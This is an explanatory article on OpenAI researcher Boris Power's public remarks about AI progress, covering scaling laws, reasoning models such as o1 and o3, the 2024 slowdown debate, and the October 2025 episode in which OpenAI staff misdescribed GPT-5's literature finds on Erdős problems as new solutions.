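# Boris Power's public posts on the pace of progress toward AGI

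## Boris Power's role at OpenAI and the record of posts

Boris Power is head of applied research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Power posts on the social network X about model launches and how fast AI is advancing, and in October 2025 posted about a set of mathematical problems. People outside the company read such posts for hints about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Power is not known to have given a date for AGI in any public post.

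### From computer Go to OpenAI

Power came to AI through board games. In *OpenAI’s Boris Power On Empowering the Engineer and the Implications of ChatGPT*, an interview with Aparna Dhinakaran for the AI monitoring software company Arize, Power recalls playing chess when young and spending long hours analysing lines with a computer. Power then took up programming, took a degree in artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, and began a PhD on computer Go. The method, by Power's account, was very similar to AlphaGo's, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Power left the PhD after finding the practical side of AI more enjoyable. The Org's career profile, *Boris Power*, includes the phrase "pursued a PhD in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which a quick reader could mistake for a finished doctorate.

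Power then worked as a software engineer at Skyscanner, the flight-search company, and as lead data scientist at the consultancy Mudano, becoming a senior manager in data science at Accenture after it bought Mudano. Power was also an early user of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, and wanted to know what financial firms could do with it.

The interview is undated, but Power mentions that ChatGPT launched five months earlier and that plugins for GPT-4 arrived about a month earlier, which puts the conversation in or near April 2023. Power had then been at OpenAI for "just over two years", so the start date falls in early 2021. In 2023 Power's team was Partnerships Research, part of applied research, and in August 2025 the company still described Power as the person who leads research partnerships. The Org's profile and SynBioBeta's *Boris Power*, a conference biography, describe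 Power as the head of applied research and a technical adviser to the OpenAI Startup Fund. Both are undated, so the year of the promotion (if it was one) is unclear.

### What applied research does

SynBioBeta's biography describes the group's work as solving commercially valuable problems with the newest AI. Power told Dhinakaran that the team works with companies that want to use the models, and tries to find out what the models can do and what they are not yet good enough for. One tool for this was OpenAI Evals, a public library to which the company invited outsiders to contribute tasks that GPT-4 could not reliably solve. The team's work helped OpenAI's researchers learn which weaknesses to work on and customers learn what they could sensibly attempt.

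This work requires access to models before their public release. In spring 2023, the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images had a single outside customer, Be My Eyes, an app for blind and visually impaired people. Users had previously waited perhaps five minutes for a volunteer to describe a photograph, while the model answered within ten seconds. Power had already seen people use it to browse fashion magazines, which they would not have bothered a volunteer with.

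A later project shows how long results can stay private. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes GPT-4b micro, a protein-design model that the company built with the biotech firm Retro Biosciences, and credits Power under leadership. OpenAI started from a scaled-down GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. Retro's scientists then used it to design new versions of two of the Yamanaka factors, proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. More than 30% of the model's designs for the first protein were better than the natural version at switching on key stem-cell markers, compared with typically under 10% in conventional screens. For the second protein, the hit rate was close to 50%. The main finding dates from early 2025, but OpenAI didn't publish it until 22 August and never made the model broadly available.

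The gap was longer still for reasoning models, language models that OpenAI trains to work through a problem at length before answering. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a project at the company produced the first convincing results in mid-2023. The public saw o1, the first such model, in September 2024. Nothing connects Power with that project, and Pachocki's view of its significance is not evidence of what Power thought. But the episode shows that, for over a year, people inside OpenAI could have had good reasons for optimism that they could not make public.

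The same job gives Power an interest in how people receive the models. Applied research needs partners, who come when they believe the technology is good and getting better. Power ends a comment in the Retro announcement by looking forward to what "more teams" will do with OpenAI's models, which is close to an invitation. In the interview, Dhinakaran asked whether closed or open-source models would prevail, granting that it might be a biased question to put to Power. Power expected both to last, but thought the most capable models should stay closed, or at least behind an interface where OpenAI can watch for misuse. The safety argument is serious, but OpenAI also earns its money from this arrangement.

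So an outsider cannot tell how much of the enthusiasm in a post comes from unreleased work and how much from wanting the product to do well, and Power may not be able to tell either.

### AGI, timelines and three kinds of statement

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most work that earns money. A model that outperformed every mathematician but could not do most other paid work would not qualify. The term is central to the company's mission, which OpenAI (2023) gives as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

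In practice, people use the word more loosely, including OpenAI's own staff. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company presented GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era", and that its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". The phrase "AGI era" doesn't specify a threshold, and such an era could begin before any system had passed the charter's test. When someone at OpenAI writes that AGI is near, they may mean either the charter's definition or this looser one.

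An AGI timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. It can be a year, a range of years, or a probability by some date, such as "50% by 2032". Two people can give the same year and still disagree if one uses the charter's test for AGI and the other uses an easier one.

Only some remarks about progress contain a timeline. A *dated forecast* names an outcome and a time, so later readers can check it against what happened. A *claim about the rate of progress* describes how quickly something is changing, such as prices, error rates, or the length of task a model can manage. Turning a rate into a date also requires knowing how much progress is still needed, and people who agree about the rate often disagree widely about that. A *reaction to a single result* expresses surprise or admiration at one thing a model has done.

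Reactions are the easiest posts to read too much into. Suppose, in an example with invented people and numbers, that a model proves a theorem that no one had managed to prove in thirty years, and two researchers, Ana and Ben, each post, "Wow. I did not think I would see this so soon." Before the proof, Ana gave AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and Ben gave it 5%. Both think such a proof is twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it does not, so by Bayes' rule each should double their odds. Ana moves from 60% to 75% and Ben from 5% to a little under 10%, so their estimates remain far apart even though their posts are identical.

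The post also doesn't show whether progress has sped up. Suppose the model's score on a test of mathematical skill had been rising by five points a year, and proving the theorem required a score of 80. The model would prove it in the year its score passed 80. The proof would look sudden because a theorem is either proved or not, even though the model's skill had kept improving at the same rate. Ana and Ben would have been surprised because they had misjudged the model's skill or the theorem's difficulty.

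Power wrote in the Retro announcement that "problems that once took years can shift in days" when researchers bring deep knowledge of their own field to OpenAI's tools. This is a claim about the speed of research, and neither it nor the evidence in the announcement gives a date for AGI. The announcement supports the claim best for proposing new protein sequences. The model's designs for the first protein differed from the natural one by more than 100 amino acids on average, whereas 15 years of work on one family of hybrid proteins had produced variants that differed by five. The laboratory work did not speed up to the same degree. Cells still took a week or more to show the relevant markers, and months passed between the finding in early 2025 and its publication in August, by which time the teams had replicated it across donors and cell types.

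### The posts that remain

Power posts often, but readers can now check few of his posts against exact words and a date. On the pace of progress, his post of 17 October 2025 about AI and Paul Erdős's mathematical questions stands out as traceable. It survives because other people quoted it and argued over it. Posts preserved this way are a poor sample of anyone's opinions, since people quote what startles or annoys them and ignore more measured remarks.

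### The 2023 interview as a check

The Arize interview is useful despite its age and rough automatic transcript, because a long conversation has room for qualifications that a post leaves out. Asked about open and closed models, Power told Dhinakaran, "I usually like to look at trends and then start projecting", and much of the rest of the interview takes the same approach. OpenAI had cut its prices threefold about eight months earlier, then a further tenfold when it released ChatGPT to developers. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens (a token is roughly a word), GPT-4 could take 8,000, and an experimental version could take 32,000. Power also cited a fall in hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, from 40% to 2% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on some examples. Power was not sure the problem needed a new method, since scale and the existing approaches kept reducing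 it.

Power came closest to a dated forecast when discussing agents, programs that let a model plan and carry out a chain of steps by itself. Auto-GPT, an open-source agent built on GPT-4, was attracting a lot of attention that month. Power had tried the demos and thought them overhyped, because either GPT-4 could already do the task with a good prompt or the agent made a few mistakes at each stage and failed. But Power said the idea was good and that models "might be there in a year or two".

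A person can reasonably dismiss the demo and still expect the product soon, because a moderate improvement in the model can turn an unreliable agent into a useful one. If an agent has to get ten steps right in a row, with independent errors, it finishes about 35% of the time at 90% reliability per step and about 90% of the time at 99%. These numbers are illustrative and not Power's.

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that reasoning models operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects, which supports the direction of Power's forecast. Whether models were "there" by the spring of 2025, when Power's two years ran out, depends on what "there" meant, which Power never specified. Power also hedged the remark with "maybe" and "might", so it would have been hard to call wrong in any case. Power was sceptical of an outsider's agent but, a moment later,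 "more excited" about OpenAI's own plugins.

Other passages in the Arize interview are hard to square with a belief that AGI in the charter's sense was close. Power said that language models were jacks of all trades that fell short of a human expert in any one specialty, and that people would probably want an expert checking the output "for a long time". Part of the reason was trust, since people hold machines such as self-driving cars to a higher standard than each other, so the remark is weaker evidence about capability than it looks. Still, Power pictured a near future in which workers each manage ten AI assistants and review their output, which is some distance from highly autonomous systems.

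Dhinakaran did not ask when AGI would come, and Power did not volunteer a view. "AGI" appears once in the transcript, where Power compares GPT-4 with what Auto-GPT "or maybe AGI can do". This is almost certainly an automatic transcription error for "BabyAGI", another popular agent demo that spring.

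## Scaling, reasoning models and the dispute over a slowdown, 2022 to September 2025

Power gave his 2023 interview early in a period of much debate about the trends he liked to project. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and its first reasoning model, o1, that September. It announced o3 in December 2024 and launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains. A news index links Power to coverage of GPT-4o and o1, but there is no post by him on any of these launches or the slowdown reports that can be traced with its wording and date, and so no replies to assess.

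That leaves the interview and Power's comment in the Retro announcement of August 2025. The interview was partly about models' errors and prices, and the comment was about the speed of research, so comparing them tells us little and doesn't show that his view changed. The dispute still matters for interpreting what Power wrote later, because anyone at OpenAI who wrote about progress after 2024 was writing for people who had followed the dispute.

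### Scaling laws

Scaling means improving a model by training it with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The case for it rests on a measurement called loss. During pretraining, the main phase of training, a language model predicts the next token in a text. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model typically gives that token a probability of one in four, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the model's perplexity, which is 4 in this example. This means its predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

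Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows, provided that the model and its data grow too:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Using ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%.

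Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4. A tenfold increase in computing power would lower the loss to 1.78 and the perplexity to 5.9. Another tenfold increase would lower them to 1.59 and 4.9. The second step reduces the loss slightly less than the first, despite using ten times as much computing power. Halving the initial loss would take 2^20 times the original computing power, or about a million times.

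Diminishing returns have been part of the scaling law since 2020. People who believed in scaling thought that it was expensive but predictable, and that a modest fall in loss would keep bringing abilities that people would pay for.

GPT-4 provided good evidence that a large model's loss can be predicted from smaller ones. OpenAI's technical report on the model (2023) describes how the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code, using small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI's curve included a constant for the part of the text that no model could predict, since a pure power law would eventually bring the loss toward zero.

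Forecasting whether a lower loss will make a model more useful is much harder. A model can lower its loss by learning chemistry, or by getting slightly better at predicting a journalist's choice of adjective. Power's evidence in the interview was mostly practical (fewer false statements, longer inputs, lower prices), and those trends can continue or stop without much change in the loss curve. GPT-4o, for instance, cost developers half as much as the model before it, which was progress for customers but little evidence of what a much larger model would do.

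### What changed with o1

With o1, OpenAI greatly increased inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. A model produces text one token at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computing power, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about a hundred times the inference compute of one that writes 100.

Telling a model to write more does not help much if it wanders. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate finished text, and people seldom publish their false starts. OpenAI therefore used reinforcement learning. Roughly, the model attempts a problem many times, a check rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes the habits behind those attempts more likely. Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI as saying that o1 learned this way to notice and correct its mistakes,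 break hard steps into easier ones, and try something else when an approach was failing. Willison thought this would help most with prompts where a good answer requires backtracking. He disliked the word "reasoning" because it has no robust definition for language models, but accepted it as adequate.

OpenAI's launch post for o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), compares the model with GPT-4o on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-question test for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing almost never works.

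| Model and method | Average share solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| o1, one attempt per question | 74% |
| o1, most common answer of 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as picked by a scoring model | 93% |

The jump from 12% to 74% reflects both o1's new training and the much longer working it wrote. The later rows all use the same model, so their gains come from using more computation while it answers, with the scoring model's help in the last row.

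If a model finds the right answer in 40% of its attempts and its errors are scattered over many different numbers, the right answer will almost always be the most common of 64, so voting will select it. But if the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, adding more votes won't help. That is probably why 64 times the attempts added just nine percentage points. Voting also has diminishing returns, and a company has to pay for the extra attempts on every question, whereas it pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over all its users.

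The exam also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can instantly check a three-digit answer and easily reward correct attempts. A legal strategy or a plan for a new product is harder to check. OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most economically valuable work, and much of the uncertainty in 2024 was about how far reinforcement learning would carry over to jobs without easily checked answers.

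Reasoning models also complicate Power's 2023 doubt about whether hallucinations needed a new method. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to turn its base models into helpful assistants, so o1 was arguably an existing approach taken much further, though one could as reasonably call it a new method. Power was talking about false statements, not progress in general, and I would not count the remark as either right or wrong.

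### The November 2024 reports and the replies

Two months after o1 came out, the argument turned to Orion, the large model OpenAI was preparing as its next flagship. Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024) traced some of the doubts to OpenAI's employees and noted that the industry had bet billions on ever larger models. The newsletter Transformer collected that week's reports from The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters. Orion was better than earlier models, but the improvement was "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It had also missed OpenAI's target, and the company did not yet consider it good enough to release.

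These reports came from people close to the work, who had little reason to understate the model's quality. But "quality" here is a judgement about how good the model seemed, and the disappointment could have had several causes. The increase in computing power from GPT-4 to Orion may have been a smaller multiple than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in which case the scaling law would predict a smaller improvement. Good training text may have been running short. The loss may have fallen as predicted without making the model noticeably more useful. Or the scaling curve may have flattened. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing Orion's loss and the computing power used to train it, and OpenAI published neither at the time.

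Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall" on 14 November. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) interpreted the post as a response to the reports.

The fuller reply was that reasoning models had opened a second route. Even if pretraining was yielding less for the money, a company could use additional computing power for reinforcement learning and longer answers. OpenAI's September material on o1, which Willison quotes, predated the bad press and described the constraints on scaling the new approach as substantially different from those on pretraining. It added that the company was still investigating them.

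OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. Nat McAleese of OpenAI, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *o3 oh my*, attributed the model's strength to "further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1". McAleese put its estimated rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, above 2,700, higher than Pachocki's, and had expected that milestone to take longer.

François Chollet, who had designed the ARC-AGI-1 test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, was less invested in OpenAI's success. According to his figures, quoted in Willison (2024), scores on the test took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The extra computing power roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 missed, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Chollet called o3's results a "step-function increase" and thought that everyone's intuitions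 about AI would need updating. He also noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles, so the comparison with GPT-3 is not exact. Even so, a rise from 5% to 75.7% in one year is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress as a whole had stalled.

By January 2025 some observers had swung to the opposite extreme. According to Fortune (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen speculated that OpenAI might have passed a threshold after which o4 or o5 could automate AI research and "finish off the rest". On 17 January the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complained of "vague AI hype" and wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain", though he also saw o1 as a new kind of scaling. His post and Altman's, both from inside OpenAI and about nine weeks apart, differ enough in tone that neither can be taken to represent Power's view.

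### Pure scaling and GPT-5

In February 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the sceptical case again in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, this time citing the absence of GPT-5. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model and billions to spend on building it. Marcus presumed that work had begun in August 2022, when Altman first showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates. He compared the missing model to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story.

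The argument has some force, because OpenAI would very likely have released a much larger model as GPT-5 if it had been as big an advance as GPT-4. But companies choose their own product names, so OpenAI's not using the name is better evidence about its expectations than about the loss curve. A model can have exactly the loss a scaling law predicts and still disappoint people who hoped for another GPT-4.

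Marcus was attacking "pure" scaling, the idea that more data and computing power in pretraining would be enough. The success of o3 does not refute his criticism. If anything, it suggests that OpenAI needed something else. The optimists were mostly defending progress by any available method. Pretraining could have been hitting a wall while AI as a whole was not, and much of the dispute came from people using "scaling" to mean both pretraining and AI progress in general.

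GPT-5 had a troubled launch in August 2025, and many people took it as confirmation of a slowdown. It was a modest improvement on o3 but a very large one on the original GPT-4. OpenAI had released several models in between, and frequent releases make each step look smaller. If scores on a test rise by 12 points a year, a company that releases a model every two years will announce gains of 24 points, while one that releases every three months will announce gains of three. Both companies are improving at the same rate, but only the first will seem to have made a breakthrough.

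Loss avoids that illusion. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki has since proposed perplexity, which is calculated from loss, as a shared metric for limits on AI development. The proposal suggests that Pachocki expects loss to keep falling, since such a limit would have little point if pretraining had stopped improving.

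## The October 2025 post on Erdős problems and what followed

Two months after launching GPT-5, OpenAI got into trouble over a list of mathematics problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters and offered cash prizes for many of them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them at erdosproblems.com, which listed nearly 1,000 by August 2025.

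Bloom marked each problem as open or solved, but "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counts 111 problems that went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, including some with old proofs that people had only just rediscovered or checked. Regular users of the site would have known that the "open" label was provisional, but most people reading about the problems on X would not.

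### From problem 339 to Power's post

The episode began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed an open problem into ChatGPT and got back a reference to a paper that solved it. On 11 October (12 October in some time zones), Sebastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved problem 339 "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". He repeated those words in a later explanation, which Marcus quotes in *Erdosgate*.

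In Problem 339, a set of whole numbers is called a basis of order *r* if every large enough number is the sum of *r* members of the set, with repeats allowed. The squares, counting 0, are a basis of order four, because every whole number is the sum of four squares. The sum for 14 needs no repeats (9 + 4 + 1 + 0), but 15 can only be written as 9 + 4 + 1 + 1. The problem asks whether the sums of *r* different members still make up a share of all whole numbers that doesn't shrink toward zero as the numbers get larger.

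The answer is easy for a basis of order two. A sum that repeats a member has the form *a* + *a*, which is even, so every large odd number must be the sum of two different members, and half of all numbers are odd. With three members, a repeated sum has the form *a* + *a* + *b*, which can be odd or even, so this argument fails. Norbert Hegyvári, François Hennecart and Alain Plagne proved in 2003 that the answer is yes for every *r*. GPT-5 located their existing proof but added nothing to it. Finding such a proof can be hard when authors describe the same question in different terms.

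Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently taken leave from a university post to work at OpenAI. On 17 October, after thousands of queries to GPT-5, Sellke reported solutions to ten problems listed as open, including 339, and partial progress on 11 more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, Weil added that they had been "open for decades". Bubeck also posted that day about GPT-5 finding solutions, but this time he did not make clear that they were already in the literature. About 100,000 people saw his post.

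Power's post the same day was "Wow, finally large breakthroughs at previously unsolved problems!!"

No known record shows whose post Power was responding to. It was more likely Weil's, because "previously unsolved" is Weil's phrase, whereas Sellke had only called the problems "listed as open". The Decoder reports that the original posts were "mostly deleted" but doesn't say whether Power's was one of them, and there is no known correction or explanation from him.

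The post is mainly a reaction to a single result, but it also makes a factual claim, which was false because the ten problems had already been solved. "Finally" suggests that he had been waiting for something like this and didn't think earlier AI results in mathematics qualified. The post also suggests that he was learning about the work from his colleagues' posts, since anyone who had followed the searches would have known that the model was finding old papers.

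Power believed the claim quickly, which suggests he found a real breakthrough plausible. Someone who thought GPT-5 had almost no chance of solving ten open problems should have suspected that a colleague had worded the post badly. This is weak evidence about his views on capability, since he may also have simply trusted his colleagues. It is no evidence about when he expected AGI.

### Bloom's correction and OpenAI's retreat

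Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, also quotes Bloom as writing, "No need to describe it as something it's not!"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Landymore presents this as a criticism of Weil, while Marcus presents it as a response to Bubeck. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a joke about OpenAI's researchers as a group. Both men worked for OpenAI's competitors. Bloom, whose correction matters more, did not. No one in the coverage criticises Power by name. The Decoder reports only that "other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim".

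Bubeck deleted his post the next day and said that people had misunderstood him. He later acknowledged that his posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and said he had been excited about GPT-5's ability to help researchers "navigate, connect, and understand our existing body of knowledge". Marcus didn't believe him. Bubeck's post of 11 October supports his account, because he said plainly in it that the solution was 20 years old. But it also shows that he knew what the model had done, which is why The Decoder faulted him for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" six days later. Power can't rely on the same ambiguity, because nobody would call finding a solution in the existing literature a large breakthrough at an unsolved problem.

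Some critics overcorrected. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had led Sawhney to the paper he needed, and people made the false claim of novelty. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was looking "ever fuzzier", but a badly described search result is weak evidence about that either way.

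The search itself was useful. Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician at UCLA, thought AI could help mathematicians soonest with literature searches and similar tedious work. Over the following months, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems reclassified as solved, mostly by finding existing work.

### From modest results to amateurs' proofs

For Power's post to have been true, the problems had to be unsolved and the advances had to be large. New results on unsolved problems came first, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which appeared about five weeks after the post and included four new results in mathematics. GPT-5 supplied concrete steps in research already under way, while the human authors guided the work and carefully checked the proofs. They called these contributions "profound in implication", given how fast AI was improving, but "modest in scope",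 which is well short of Power's "large".

In December Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had left university without finishing a degree, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing it to be the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, so although the model had written a proof this time, the problem had not been open. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching", Barreto wrote.

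By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier solution. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the argument. Barreto used another AI tool, Aristotle, to verify it, and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, had ChatGPT write it up.

That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so even a careful attempt to solve open problems turned up more old answers than new ones.

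The result on primitive sets was considerably more important. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. Because primitive sets can be infinite, mathematicians measure their size by giving each member *a* the weight 1/(*a* ln *a*) and adding up the weights. The total for {2, 5, 9, 21} is about 0.91. Problem 1196 is whether the total for primitive sets containing only very large numbers can exceed 1 by more than a vanishing amount.

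Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* says the model solved it in about 80 minutes and wrote a paper in another 30. World-class mathematicians had tried and failed to solve it, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Tao said the solution revealed a previously undescribed connection between the way whole numbers break into factors and the theory of Markov processes, random walks in which the next step depends only on the current position.

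Roughly, the connection comes from a random walk in which each number visited divides the one before. Of any two numbers on the walk, one divides the other, so the walk can land in a primitive set at most once. The chances of its landing on each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If those chances can be matched to the weights, the sum of the weights is bounded too.

Price has said that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such solutions. Barreto helped find mathematicians who could, and in May 2026 the two of them published a paper with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others. In the acknowledgements, they credit an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro with the initial proof of the first theorem and name several ideas that people contributed elsewhere. The human authors produced and reviewed the final proofs.

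### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, seven months after Power's post, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *N* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and larger grids get close to 2*N*. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does better, as MAA's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem*, from the Mathematical Association of America, explains. The number of pairs then exceeds

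N^(1 + c / log log N)

for some positive constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks as *N* grows, though extremely slowly: between a million points and 10^100 points it only about halves. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, so that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs would grow no faster than N^(1 + ε). OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this limit. For some fixed positive ε, the number of pairs outgrows N^(1 + ε) for arbitrarily large *N*.

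Most people who had worked on the problem believed the conjecture and had tried to prove it. The model looked for a counterexample and found one using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus quotes Bloom's view that such models often do best by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed", helped by their familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

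Mathematicians still had to extract the proof from a long transcript of the model's work and rewrite it. Nine of them published a companion paper that discussed the proof's correctness and importance and gave a streamlined version, and within weeks others had substantially improved the result. In *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, Hulick (2026) accepts that the result is correct but sees problems for how mathematicians check proofs, give credit and keep research open. The original paper lists its author only as "OpenAI".

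This was a large breakthrough on a previously unsolved problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. OpenAI had solicited that commentary, and another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was joining the company. Mathematicians' own work is better evidence. Bloom, who had corrected Weil in October, built on OpenAI's result with three colleagues, using related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

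### What the sequence says about pace

Later events do not make the October post true. Power wrote that breakthroughs had happened, and on 17 October they had not. He would have been right, with about five months to spare, if he had predicted that an AI model would make a large breakthrough on an unsolved Erdős problem within a year, but he did not predict that and should not get credit for it.

The later results count against the strongest reading of the embarrassment, that models could only look up other people's mathematics. They also show that anyone who in October expected AI to stay at literature search for years was badly wrong. Between October and May, the best publicly known AI work on these problems went from finding old proofs to producing a result that mathematicians immediately built on. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by its then-unreleased model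 Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

It is harder to say how much of this came from better models. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* argues that the unit distance result needs controls before anyone treats it as a jump in capability. One such control would be to give an older model the same problem, prompts and computing budget. More people were also trying. Two mathematicians ran the searches in October, and by spring hobbyists and several companies were working through Bloom's list. More attempts produce more successes even if the models stay the same. But effort alone doesn't explain problem 1196 well, since experts had worked on it and Price needed only one prompt.

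Reports of successes usually leave out the failures, but in May a separate DeepMind team reported both. Its most capable agent had solved nine of 353 open problems (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. In August Bloom's site still listed 652 problems as open and 565 as solved.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a stricter test in September. Bloom selected 68 significant problems that were still open in August, and AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean check can't show whether a problem had already been solved, so the test also depends on Bloom's knowledge of the literature. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that even a new and correct solution may not contain a major new idea, since a small change to a known method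 sometimes solves a famous problem.

Power may have posted about some of these results, but no post by him on AI mathematics or AGI between his October post and December 2026 can be traced with its exact words and date.
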